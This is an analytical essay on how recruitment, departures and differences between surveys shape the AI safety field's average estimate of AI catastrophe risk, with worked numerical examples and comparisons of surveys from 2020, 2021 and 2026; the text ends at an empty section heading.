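The older research institutes have shrunk or closed. MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute each had about ten researchers in 2022, and McAleese marks both as no longer doing technical research in 2024. MIRI now appears on the non-technical list as an advocacy group of five people. Because MIRI's staff are pessimistic, its shrinking would by itself lower the field's average estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe.

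Conference papers show part of the same shift. Until 2022 the largest topic was adversarial robustness, protecting models from inputs designed to fool them. Interpretability overtook it in 2023 and is now the largest topic over the whole period, with 657 papers. Dangerous-capability evaluations, the specialism that grew fastest from nothing in McAleese's lists, produced only 55, so a sample of conference authors would include few people from that specialism.

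Organisations founded in 2023 or later employ 40% of the people on the 2025 lists, but not all of those people are new to the field. Marius Hobbhahn was a doctoral student in the 2022 count, listed among people outside the named organisations. He later founded Apollo Research, an evaluations group that now has 19 people. Classifying people by the age of their employer would count him as new, even though he was already in the field in 2022.

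### Since the 2025 count

No recount for 2026 seems to have appeared. If McAleese's growth rates held for another year, the field would have about 1,380 people by September 2026, and at least 71% of them would have joined since 2022. Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, a programme that pairs aspiring safety researchers with mentors, gives a similar rate in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), where he writes that the supply of working researchers was growing by 25% a year. His figure is weaker confirmation than an independent estimate would be, because he had supplied McAleese with data on organisations.

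Kidd also reports that applications to MATS were growing much faster, by a factor of 1.8 a year. By one estimate, 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026, about twice McAleese's figure for the whole field in 2025. Many are very junior, and organisations complain that they have too few senior people to supervise them, so many fellows may never get a job in the field. Whether fellows count as members could affect the share of entrants more than any of the corrections above.

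The most direct evidence would be a survey that asked people when they started working on AI safety. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) comes close, with a survey of 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, mostly recruited through the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Their mean experience was 4.4 years, and 38 of them (41%) reported three years or fewer.

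That is well below 64%, but the survey makes the field look more experienced than it is. The conference invitations went to people with at least one published paper or a senior post, which excludes many beginners. The question also covered research on "AI or AI-related topics", so experience outside safety counts.

The wording of the question makes a large difference. *Expert Survey* (2025), a poll about research priorities in AI reliability and security, asked respondents how many years they had spent in their main area of expertise. The most common answer was five to ten years, and the least common was fewer than three. A professor who worked on computer vision for ten years and took up AI safety last spring could truthfully answer "ten" in both surveys.

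## What people believed before they joined

Probably well over half of the people in AI safety have joined since 2022, so the field's average estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe depends heavily on what they believed when they arrived. They are not a random sample of the people who could have joined, because a researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% has a much stronger reason to change career than one who puts it at 1%.

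### How joining raises the average

Suppose the field recruits from a pool of 1,000 researchers who never change their minds. Of these, 600 put the chance of catastrophe at 1%, 300 put it at 10% and 100 put it at 50%, so the mean estimate is 8.6%. While safety jobs are scarce and badly paid, 0.5% of the first group join, along with 5% of the second and 20% of the third. When pay and prestige later improve, the rate rises to 5% in the first group and 10% in the second, but stays at 20% in the third.

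| Credence | Researchers in the pool | Entrants when jobs are scarce | Entrants when pay and prestige improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 600 | 3 | 30 |
| 10% | 300 | 15 | 30 |
| 50% | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 38 | 80 |
| Mean credence | 8.6% | 30% | 17% |

The early entrants' estimates of AI catastrophe are more than three times as high as those of the pool they came from, and the later entrants' are about twice as high. If the first 38 people were the whole field and 80 people like the later entrants joined them, the field's mean estimate would fall from 30% to 21%.

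The size of the gap follows a simple formula:

entrants' mean = pool's mean + (covariance of credence and joining rate) ÷ (average joining rate)

The covariance measures how strongly the joining rate rises with credence. It adds 21.7 points to the pool's mean in the first case and 8 points in the second. If everyone became twice as likely to join, the covariance and the average rate would both double, and the entrants' mean would stay at 30%. If everyone's rate instead rose by five percentage points, the average rate would rise from 3.8% to 8.8% but the covariance would stay the same. The entrants' mean would then fall to 18%. So growth lowers the entrants' average only if the joining rate rises by a larger proportion among less worried people.

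Real joining rates may not keep rising with people's estimates of the risk. Someone certain of disaster might see no point in research, and employers also choose among applicants. The formula still holds in those cases, but the covariance would be smaller and could even be negative.

Recruitment also lowers the pool's mean, which drops from 8.6% to 7.7% when the first 38 people leave. If the original joining rates continued for ten years and no new researchers arrived, only 11 of the 100 most worried people would remain in the pool, and its mean would be 3.8%. Entrants in the tenth year would average 15%, half the first-year average, because few alarmed people would be left to hire. New graduates refill the real pool every year, so the effect must be weaker in practice.

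### Entrants and outsiders

Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which a University College London team asked over 4,000 AI researchers in more than 90 countries what worries them most about AI. Only 3% named existential risks. This measures their priorities, though, and a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10% could still worry most about surveillance or fraud.

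Severin Field's survey for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* directly compared safety researchers with other AI experts. He e-mailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 answered. They rated their familiarity with various technical terms and their agreement with nine statements about AI, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements covered beliefs such as whether catastrophic risks are overstated, so the results do not give anyone's P(doom).

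| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |

The gaps are large, but the averages in the first column almost certainly come from seven people, since each is a whole number of sevenths. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from one fellowship in Cambridge, which also funded the study. A different fellowship might have given different averages.

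Field also found that experts who knew more about safety ideas were more concerned. One such idea was "instrumental convergence", the theory that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. About 21% of respondents knew the idea well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. The better people knew it, the less they agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23, equivalent to about 5% of the variation in the answers). If the seven safety researchers all knew the term well, which seems likely, the gap between them and everyone else would be enough, on a rough calculation, to produce most or all of that correlation.

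*Why do Experts Disagree* reports that the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning than the others, including topics that graduate courses cover. Critics of the field could use this result, since it may mean that the arguments for catastrophe appeal most to people with a weaker technical grounding. It could equally mean that safety researchers come from a wider range of backgrounds or have specialised in something else.

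Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes 421 people who might be on their way into the field. They responded to a survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI, that asked for forecasts of how AI would develop during 2025. About 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, and 80% of those had five years or less. Three-quarters of all respondents gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes such as human extinction. In the latest round of the AI Impacts survey, 51% of machine-learning authors gave the worst outcomes at least a 10% chance. The two questions differ, but the AI Digest respondents were probably more worried than the machine-learning authors.

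The AI Digest's results don't establish that junior people are more worried, because it found most of its respondents through its newsletter and its posts on X. People who follow a site about AI progress and its dangers tend to be interested in those dangers whatever their age. Epoch does not compare the junior respondents with the senior ones.

*Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* compares groups of machine-learning researchers, using answers that AI Impacts collected in 2022. Those with five years' experience or less in machine learning were more worried about advanced AI than their seniors, and those who had thought more about the subject were more worried than those who had thought less. If new safety researchers come mainly from the junior end of machine learning, as seems likely, they would be somewhat more worried than machine-learning researchers in general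 even if worry had no effect on who joined. Within AI safety, though, the more experienced researchers could be the more worried ones, because people who joined early took a bigger risk with their careers and may have needed stronger convictions to do so.

### Whether learning leads to worry

Field thinks that much scepticism about AI safety comes from unfamiliarity with the research. If he is right, familiarity and concern are correlated because people who learn the arguments find them persuasive. But the correlation would look the same if people who were already worried read the literature, or if both familiarity and concern came from a third source, such as friends in the field who pass on their vocabulary along with their opinions.

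Field tested persuasion by giving each respondent one of four short texts at random. Three were warnings, including a passage by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and an excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but too little to distinguish from chance. This is weak evidence against persuasion, because only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per text, and reading for less than five minutes is a poor substitute for the months of study that safety researchers have done.

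In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed 89 people who had come to a public talk at Harvard by Soares, the president of MIRI, about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment was in the 40–60% band. Machine-learning authors had given a median of 5% to a similar question in 2023, but unlike the Harvard question, it did not tell people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

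Prior familiarity with the arguments had no significant relationship with the audience's starting estimates. If learning were the main cause of worry, people who already knew the arguments well should have started with higher estimates than newcomers. The likely reason they didn't is that newcomers who spend an evening at a talk with that title are already worried. This self-selection would also hide any effect that learning had on the people who knew the arguments, so the result doesn't rule out persuasion. It suggests that people can reach very high estimates without knowing much of the literature. Newcomers also raised their estimates most after the talk, so persuasion evidently happens too.

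Records from a training course date from closer to when people joined. BlueDot Impact offered 342 people places on its alignment course in 2022, and it estimates that 18 of them worked in AI safety at the time. After surveying its alumni in January 2024, it counted 123 who worked on safety more or less full-time, 105 more than in 2022. Of these additional people, 85 had said in their applications that they wanted to work on AI safety. The other 20 had planned something else or had no plans, and BlueDot believes that most of them would not be in the field without the course.

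So about four in five of these entrants had the motivation before they started the course. That figure is more believable because BlueDot had an incentive to credit itself with as many conversions as it could. But the applications recorded career plans, not how likely applicants thought an AI catastrophe was, and some people want to work on AI safety because the research is interesting. The 85 must also have picked up their interest somewhere, probably from a book, a blog or a friend. The course records show that persuasion usually came before formal training, but not whether it came from good arguments.

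### What a worried field is evidence of

People who distrust the field's estimates often point out that its members are self-selected. Most philosophers of religion are theists, although most philosophers are not, and few people treat this as strong evidence that God exists. They reasonably assume that believers are more likely to devote a career to the subject. A high average estimate among AI safety researchers could be equally weak evidence. Selection weakens the specialists' average as evidence, but it doesn't show that outsiders are right. Philosophers of religion have presumably thought harder about the arguments for God than philosophers of physics have, and an outsider's lower estimate of AI risk may only reflect a lack of interest.

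The forecaster Nuño Sempere applies the same idea to arguments. People who fear AI spend years finding and polishing arguments for their view, while people who think the fear is silly mostly work on other things. A newcomer who reads both sides will therefore find a better-developed case for catastrophe than against it, even if equal effort would have found equally good arguments for each.

A reader who ignores this imbalance can end up with a badly wrong estimate. Suppose there are ten sound arguments for catastrophe and ten against, each strong enough to double or halve the odds. Someone who starts at 10% and hears all 20 should end at 10%. But if the community has found eight of the arguments for and only two of those against, a reader who hears those ten will multiply the odds by 64, from 1 to 9 to 64 to 9, and end at 88%. This reader weighed each argument correctly but mistakenly treated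 the arguments they heard as a fair sample of the arguments that exist.

Sempere's point is a good reason to discount the estimates of people who have read mainly one side, but it is harder to say by how much. AI companies have plenty of money and a motive to find reassuring arguments, so the search for arguments may be less one-sided than when only a few small institutes cared about the subject. Evidence from experiments on AI systems also depends less on who looks for it, although researchers still choose which experiments to run.

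Selection might also explain some of the low estimates outside the AI safety community. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. Some readers suspected that the expert sample was skewed, because 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Others replied that selection could also have lowered the superforecasters' estimates, because good forecasters who came to see a serious risk might have left forecasting for AI safety, leaving the unworried ones behind.

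The reply is right in principle, and it describes the same effect as the shrinking pool in the invented example. But departures would have to be implausibly common to explain a gap between medians. The tournament had 80 superforecasters. If 20 of them gave answers above 3%, the full group's median would reach 3% only if another 40 forecasters with answers at least that high were missing. The skew among the experts seems a likelier contributor, although it is hard to say how much of the gap it explains.

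Checking worried people's predictions would be a better way to judge whether they know something that others don't. Epoch did a version of this with the AI Digest's respondents. Those who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 predicted AI progress in 2025 about as accurately as those who expected this later. The two groups differed in when they expected powerful AI, not in how dangerous they thought it would be, and one year is a short test. Still, the results don't suggest that those who expected it sooner were better informed or more deluded.

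Steady selection would affect trends much less than selection that varies, as in the example with better pay. If the field always recruited people who were 20 points more worried than the pool, the entrants' average would still rise and fall with the pool's.

### People who changed their minds before joining

Someone who is convinced by an argument or incident in 2023 and takes a safety job in 2024 has changed their mind just as much as an existing member who raises their estimate. But the newcomer's change appears in the entrants' term of the turnover identity, not the stayers' term. A survey that followed only existing members could therefore find no change while many outsiders were becoming alarmed and joining.

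In the invented pool, suppose an incident persuades 60 of the 300 researchers with 10% estimates to raise them to 50%. The pool's mean rises from 8.6% to 11%. At the original joining rates, 47 people join instead of 38, and their average estimate is 36.7% instead of 30%. Existing safety researchers might have expected something like the incident and left their estimates unchanged. In that case, the entrants would be the only sign inside the field that anyone had learned from it.

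But the same average can arise without any learning. Suppose that there is no incident and that a new funder makes it easier for very worried people to find jobs, so 38% of the most worried group join instead of 20%. Then 56 people join, and their average is again 36.7%. From the entrants' credences alone, nobody could tell whether 60 researchers had changed their minds or a funder had helped people who were already worried find jobs. The pool's mean would differ between the two cases, because it would still be 8.6% in the second. Information about the pool is therefore more useful here than a larger survey of the field.

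The timing of a change of mind also matters. A researcher who reached an estimate of 50% in 2014 and found a safety job in 2024 raises the field's average in 2024, but does not change their mind between surveys in 2020 and 2026. The 85 BlueDot alumni who already wanted to work on AI safety in early 2022 may have formed their views well before then. Any comparison of the field between 2020 and 2026 would count them as entrants, though some may have held the same views throughout.

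If someone changed their mind between the two surveys, how much an outsider can learn from that depends on the cause. An unexpected laboratory result is new evidence about AI, and the outsider could examine it too. If the newcomer had read a ten-year-old essay for the first time, the outsider learns only that one more reader found it convincing. That is some evidence, particularly if the reader was competent and had no earlier stake in the subject. Each reader's agreement is weaker evidence when hundreds of newcomers have read the same essay on the recommendation of the same friends, because their judgements are not independent.

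The number of people who read the essay and were unconvinced also matters. The same 20 people might join the field whether the essay persuaded 20 of 30 readers or 20 of 3,000, but the first result would reflect far better on the essay. Surveys of the safety community don't reach those who rejected the argument, and even the course records don't fill this gap. At least 200 of the people to whom BlueDot offered places in 2022 were not working on safety by 2024, and they might have found the arguments weak, failed to get a job or preferred the career they had.

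In a comment on *Analysis of AI Safety surveys*, the organisers of Alignment Jam, a series of research hackathons, mentioned a detailed survey of 70 people's attitudes to arguments about AI risk. They summed it up as "what converted you" and offered to share the results privately. Such answers could help to separate people who responded to new evidence from people who came across old arguments. However, converts may misremember what changed their minds, and people who remained unconvinced are unlikely to answer a survey about conversion.

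## Who leaves, and what that does to the average

A group can become more worried because its calmest members leave. *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes a similar effect in cults, some of which seemed to hold stronger beliefs after a failed prophecy. Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, proposed that many of the doubters might have left. The usual explanation was that people who had given away their property to prepare for the end of the world could not bear to admit a mistake, so they became more fanatical.

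The term "evaporative cooling" comes from physics. Physicists can cool a cloud of atoms by trapping it behind an energy barrier that only the fastest atoms can cross. Each atom that escapes takes more than the average energy with it, so the average energy of the rest falls. A cult's doubters are like the fast atoms, because their departure shifts the average belief of those who remain. Yudkowsky mentions a member of a flying-saucer group who walked out as soon as the saucer failed to land, and he suggests that the first to leave is probably a relative sceptic who had been restraining the others.

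He describes a second effect, in which those who remain after the doubters have gone hear arguments from only one side and may become more extreme. Yudkowsky thinks this may have happened to undecided followers of the novelist Ayn Rand after her movement split. In the turnover identity, the doubters' exit counts in the leavers' term, but the later shift among those who remained counts in the stayers' term as updating, even though they had learned nothing new about the subject.

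Yudkowsky's essay relies on a handful of anecdotes. One reader replied with a 2011 Slate article, which reported that none of the later studies of failed prophecies had found a group that responded by zealously recruiting new members. Most groups made only minor adjustments to their beliefs. The behavior Yudkowsky tried to explain may therefore be rare, but a group's average estimate still rises when members with below-average estimates leave.

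### When departures raise the average

Departures raise a field's mean estimate only if the people who leave are less worried, on average, than those who stay. Suppose a field has 100 researchers who never change their minds, of whom 40 put the chance of catastrophe at 5%, 40 at 20% and 20 at 60%.

| Who leaves | Researchers left | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 22% | 20% |
| Half of the least worried group | 80 | 26.3% | 20% |
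| Half of the most worried group | 90 | 17.8% | 20% |
| Half of both groups | 70 | 21.4% | 20% |

In the last row, 30 people have left and the mean has barely changed. The median is the same in every row, so the medians that safety surveys usually publish could show no change at all after departures on this scale.

In Yudkowsky's main example, the shock was evidence against the group's belief, which gave sceptics a reason to leave. The nearest equivalent for AI safety would be AI progress stalling for several years. The incidents of summer 2026, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, supported the community's concerns, so it is hard to see why they would drive sceptics out.

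The most worried people have their own reasons to leave. Some conclude that research can't succeed in time and turn to campaigning, as MIRI did when it gave up technical work for advocacy. Others burn out, and someone who thinks disaster is nearly certain may decide to spend the remaining years on something else. A researcher who puts the risk at 2% can stay for the salary, colleagues and interesting problems. Such people were less likely to stay when safety jobs were scarce and badly paid, so better pay has probably weakened evaporative cooling in this field.

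### Leaving an employer, research or the field

A "departure" can be a change of employer, a move out of research or an exit from AI safety altogether. Each kind of departure removes a person from different survey lists.

| Move | Lists that lose the person | Lists that may keep them |
|---|---|---|
| From one safety employer to another | Staff of the old employer | Most others |
| From research to advocacy or policy | Authors of conference papers | Staff of safety organisations, guests at summits for the field's leaders |
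| From safety to other AI work | Staff of safety organisations | Authors of conference papers, staff of AI companies |
| Out of AI altogether | All of them | None |

Leaving an organization can also add a researcher to a survey's sampling frame. The August 2020 survey of safety researchers did not invite OpenAI's staff, so a researcher who left OpenAI for an invited non-profit would have become eligible.

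### How many people drop out

The best retention figures come from effective altruism, the philanthropic movement from which AI safety has recruited many of its members. Todd (2020), in *More empirical data on value drift*, reviewed six estimates of how many people drop out, meaning they stop both engaging with the movement and doing work it considers high-impact. Of 69 people on the attendance list of a 2014 retreat, about 10 (14%) had dropped out six years later. One of the 24 speakers and none of the 14 staff had dropped out.

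Another estimate came from the movement's own survey. About 1,500 people took it in 2014, but only 885 respondents in 2018 said they had joined by 2014, which suggests that 40% had left within four years. Some of that 40% had presumably stayed in the movement but not taken the 2018 survey.

Overall, Todd estimated that 10% of highly engaged people with friends in the movement drop out within five years, compared with 20% of the 2,000 or so most engaged people and 40% of people who had pledged donations but were otherwise not very involved. He warned that the movement had not yet been through a major scandal. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been one of the movement's largest donors, collapsed in 2022, so dropping out may have become more common since.

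An earlier and cruder analysis, *Empirical data on value drift*, followed 38 committed donors whom its author knew and found that about half had drifted over five years. "Drift" included cutting back, and only about two of the 16 most dedicated donors seem to have stopped altogether. Life changes such as starting work, moving city or having children were a large factor for many of those who drifted. Such departures probably have little to do with beliefs about AI, so they would leave a field's average estimate roughly unchanged.

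These rates are not unusual for a movement. *Retention in EA* compares Todd's 20% with five-year dropout rates of 14–26% for vegetarians and 54% for highly involved teenagers in Southern Baptist megachurches, though the comparisons are very rough.

People who were new or less involved dropped out most often, which matters for the AI safety community because most of its members have joined since 2022. If newer and less involved people are also less worried, their exits would raise the average, as Yudkowsky described. But none of these estimates measures what the dropouts believed.

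Training programmes track jobs more closely. MATS claims in *Apply to MATS 9.0* that 80% of the alumni who graduated before 2025 work on AI safety or security, and gives about the same figure in *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*. Both posts advertise the programme. Some of the other 20% may never have found a safety job, so they can't all be counted as people who left the field.

Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* gives the figure some outside support. It also found that about 80% of 647 people from nine fellowships, including MATS, were working in AI safety. Clay judged this by eye, without a formal definition, and calls the result directional. His data covers only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, and it includes current participants, who have had no chance to leave. About 30 people (4.5%) worked at frontier AI companies outside the safety teams. A survey of AI company staff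 could still reach them, but a survey of safety organisations would not.

Follow-up surveys have a worse problem, because people who have left the field are probably the least likely to answer. MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 replies, from a programme that had trained over 400 people. It warns of a strong bias towards engaged alumni.

### Departures from OpenAI and the end of an institute

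In May 2024, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who led a safety team with him, resigned. William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo had already left that year, and OpenAI had reportedly fired Leopold Aschenbrenner for leaking information (Fortune, 2024). That August, *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported Kokotajlo's estimate that nearly half of the staff who had focused on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months.

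Kokotajlo did not give reasons for every resignation. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI*, he believes his former colleagues broadly shared his view that OpenAI was close to artificial general intelligence and unprepared for it. This is second-hand evidence from someone who had himself resigned. If he is right, the most worried people left, and the average estimate of catastrophe among OpenAI's remaining safety staff fell.

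The field's average would have moved much less, because several of these people stayed in the field. Leike now co-leads alignment science at Anthropic, as Ryan Kidd mentions in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, and Kokotajlo went on to forecast AI progress at the AI Futures Project. Aschenbrenner, who started an investment fund, is harder to classify.

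Some people may have left safety work without leaving OpenAI. In October 2024 Miles Brundage resigned, and Fortune reported that OpenAI was disbanding the AGI Readiness team he had led and moving its staff to other teams. Such reassignments are easy to miss when they happen one person at a time, because there is no resignation to announce.

Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute closed in the same year. According to the institute, the Oxford faculty it belonged to froze its fundraising and hiring in 2020, decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, and closed it on 16 April 2024. For its last four years, the institute could hardly replace people who left. In its farewell statement, the institute predicts that alumni will continue the same research in Oxford and elsewhere, but it gives no numbers. An institute's closure is weak evidence that its members left the field,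 though a survey that recruits through institutions could still lose touch with them.

### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 was the most widely read departure of the year, but he probably wasn't part of the AI safety community. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that he worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Pretraining is the stage at which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. Work on it makes models more capable, and McAleese's counts of safety staff would not include it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic researcher quits over 'out of control' AI fears* reports that Coxon had also quit OpenAI, but his work there was on pretraining too.

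Jacob Coxon left Anthropic after four months, before any of his shares vested, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He called for more coordination between companies and suggested that even a temporary pause on improving models could be necessary. The coverage does not name his next employer. If he becomes a full-time advocate, a count of the field should record him as an entrant.

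His resignation post did not state a probability either. The Indian Express' *'Gambling with our lives'* quotes his claim that people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade", but "could" might mean 1% or 60%. The numerical estimate that week was Hubinger's, at over 10%, and he stayed at Anthropic.

### How large the effect could be

None of these data include leavers' estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe. The retention studies record involvement, the training programmes record jobs, and the reporting on OpenAI rests largely on one former colleague's impression. We can still calculate how much departures would change the average estimate under different assumptions.

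If 5% of a field's members leave each year, about 23% are gone after five years, close to Todd's estimate for the most engaged effective altruists. If 15% leave each year, 56% are gone after five years, slightly more than the half who drifted in the cruder analysis. The table gives the leavers' term for both shares and for three possible gaps between the mean estimates of stayers and leavers.

| Gap between stayers and leavers | Effect after five years at 5% a year | Effect after five years at 15% a year |
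|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1.1 points | 2.8 points |
| 10 points | 2.3 points | 5.6 points |
| 20 points | 4.5 points | 11.1 points |

The average rises if the people who leave were less worried than those who stay, and falls by the same amount if they were more worried by the same margin.

Estimates can't go below zero, which limits how far departures can raise a low average. Suppose the mean starts at 10%. Even if everyone who left put the risk at zero, the mean among those who stayed would be only 12.9% at the lower exit rate and 22.5% at the higher one. If those who left were half as worried as those who stayed, which is more believable, the figures would be 11.3% and 13.9%. So departures alone could hardly have raised the mean from 10% to 25% in five years, which is how much the headline medians rose between 2020 and 2026. The mean in 2020 may well have been higher than the 10% median,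 however, which would leave more room for departures to raise it.

Growth dilutes the effect further. At an exit rate of 15% a year, 154 of the 400 people in McAleese's 2022 count would have left by 2025. Suppose they were 20 points less worried than both the stayers and the newcomers. The leavers' term would be 7.7 points, but if those 154 people had stayed, the 2025 average would have been only 2.5 points lower, because the newcomers would have outnumbered them by more than five to one. At an exit rate of 5% a year, the leavers' term would be 2.9 points, and the 2025 average would have been 1 point lower had they stayed.

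Departures also raise the share of the 2025 field that must be new. That share is 64% if nobody left, 69% if 5% of people left each year, and 78% if 15% did.

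## Three surveys of safety researchers that reached different groups

Departures could explain only part of the rise in safety researchers' median estimate from 10% in 2020 to 25% in 2026. Some of the rest may come from differences between the surveys rather than changes in the field, because the organisers invited different people and asked them about different events.

| | August 2020 | May 2021 | February 2026 |
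|---|---|---|---|
| Invited | 135 researchers, mostly at safety and governance organisations | About 117 people in seven groups | Guests at a summit for leaders in the field |
| Answered | 75 (56%) | 44 (38%) | 59 who agreed to publication |
| Event | Existential catastrophe due to AI | Future loses a drastic share of its value, for either of two AI-related reasons | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause |
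| Deadline | None | None | 2100 |
| Median | 10% | 20% and 30% | 25% |
| Mean | 23% | 30% and 40% | 34% |

The 2020 and 2021 surveys are the most useful pair to compare. They were only nine months apart, so relatively few people can have joined or left the field between them, and the 2021 organiser published every answer with the names removed.

### August 2020 and May 2021

The August 2020 organisers invited people from at least twelve organisations and tried to restrict the survey to those who had taken time to form their own views about existential risk from AI. The May 2021 organiser also invited people from four of these organisations: MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), CHAI and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The rest of the 2020 list included several small institutes and two bodies that work on AI policy more broadly, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging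 Technology and the Partnership on AI.

The organisers mainly wanted to know which kind of catastrophe researchers thought most likely if one happened. The medians were 10% to 12.5% for each of five scenarios and 20% for anything else. The median respondent rated their confidence in these estimates at 2, on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds of a fair die). The 10% overall estimate came from a separate question, in which the organisers counted any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently, including a war in which AI was only a major risk factor.

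A MIRI employee ran the May 2021 survey. He wrote directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI, and he asked representatives at OpenAI, DeepMind, FHI, CHAI and Open Philanthropy to forward the survey to colleagues who worked on long-term AI topics. Its two main questions were both about a drastic loss of the future's value. The research question was about a loss caused by too little technical safety research, compared with a world in which ten thousand top researchers work on safety for 200 years before anyone builds human-level AI. The misalignment question was about a loss caused by AI systems that don't do what their deployers wanted.

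One respondent gave ranges instead of single figures, which leaves 43 usable pairs of answers. The answer to the misalignment question was higher in 29 pairs, equal in nine and lower in five. One person answered 20% and 90%, explaining that technical research is necessary but far from sufficient. The mean answers for the two causes of disaster were ten points apart, even though the same people gave both on the same day.

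The 2020 mean of 23% was below both means from 2021. But the 2020 question should have drawn the highest answers, because its definition covers misuse and war as well as misalignment, as one of the 2020 organisers pointed out when the 2021 results appeared.

In 2017 the organiser of the 2021 survey had estimated that at least 80% of researchers at MIRI, FHI, CHAI, OpenAI and DeepMind would put the chance of a drastic loss from unsolved technical safety problems above 10%. In the survey, 11 of the 19 researchers who named one of these employers (58%) gave an answer above 10% to the research question. He suspected that changes in the field since 2017 explained part of the shortfall, though he also thought his original claim had been too confident. Another five of the 19 answered exactly 10%, so a prediction of "at least 10%" would have been correct, with 16 of 19 (84%). People often answer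 in round numbers, so a share measured at a round threshold can change a lot when "more than" becomes "at least".

### Matching MIRI's share

In 2021, five of the 27 people who named an employer worked at MIRI, compared with one of 43 in 2020. The five at MIRI answered the misalignment question with 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%, an average of 80%. The other 22 averaged 28%, and all 27 averaged 37%.

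To estimate what the 27 would have averaged with MIRI's 2020 share, we give MIRI a weight of 1/43, or 2.3%, and the others the remaining 97.7%:

0.023 × 80% + 0.977 × 27.8% = 29%

Matching MIRI's share reduces the 14-point gap between 37% and the 2020 mean of 23% to about 6 points. The result is different for the research question.

| Mean answer | Misalignment question | Research question |
|---|---|---|
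| All 43 usable answers | 40% | 30% |
| The 27 who named an employer | 37% | 28% |
| Of whom at MIRI (5) | 80% | 70% |
| Of whom elsewhere (22) | 28% | 19% |
| The 27, with MIRI at its 2020 share | 29% | 20% |
| August 2020, all 75 respondents | 23% | 23% |

The raw averages suggest that worry rose in nine months, by 7 points on the research question and 17 on the other. After reweighting, the mean is 3 points below the 2020 figure on the research question and 6 points above it on the other.

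The reweighting works in only one direction because the 2020 organisers published summary figures and do not seem to have released individual answers. Kitagawa's full split needs each group's mean at both dates, so it can't be calculated from the published figures. But the single MIRI respondent in 2020 can't have affected that year's average much. If that person answered 80%, the other 74 averaged about 22%.

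Missing affiliations are a bigger problem. Thirty-two people named no employer in 2020, and 17 named none in 2021. The 16 in 2021 who gave single figures averaged 45% on the misalignment question, well above the 28% average for respondents who named an employer other than MIRI. If none of the 16 worked at MIRI, grouping them with the other non-MIRI respondents and reweighting all 43 answers gives a mean of 36%, which is 13 points above 2020 instead of 6.

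If about five of the 16 respondents who left the employer field blank worked at MIRI and answered like their colleagues, and the rest answered like respondents who named other employers, the group's average would be about 45%, which matches the actual figure. Ten of MIRI's 17 invitees would then have replied, or 59%, compared with 38% of all invitees. That is believable for a survey run by a colleague. The organiser checked whether MIRI staff had replied unusually often. They made up about 15% of the people invited and 19% of those who named an employer, but his check could not cover people who left the field blank.

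### The difference in medians

The median answer to the misalignment question among the 27 named respondents is 30% with or without reweighting. MIRI's answers are all in the top half, so reducing their weight moves the midpoint down the list, but only to another answer of 30%. The median of the 22 respondents outside MIRI is 26%. In 2020, the median of the whole sample was 10%.

At least half of the 2020 respondents therefore gave 10% or less, whereas only six of the 22 did so on the misalignment question. If half of all safety researchers held estimates that low, a random sample of 22 would include six or fewer of them about one time in 40. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference in medians, although the 2020 sample also has sampling error. The remaining 6-point difference in means is weaker evidence of a real difference, because the standard error for 22 answers this varied is about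 4 points.

The answers to the research question were again different. Half of the 22 answered 10% or less, and the median for all 22 was 12.5%, close to the 2020 figure. Among all respondents not known to work at MIRI, the median was 15%, a little above the 10% quoted in the survey's discussion thread.

So most of the difference that remains after reweighting depends on comparing the 2020 question with the misalignment question rather than the research question. That seems the better choice, since the research question excludes disasters that more research would not have prevented. But anyone who thinks research could prevent most AI catastrophes should have given similar answers to all three questions.

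### Institutions and kinds of work

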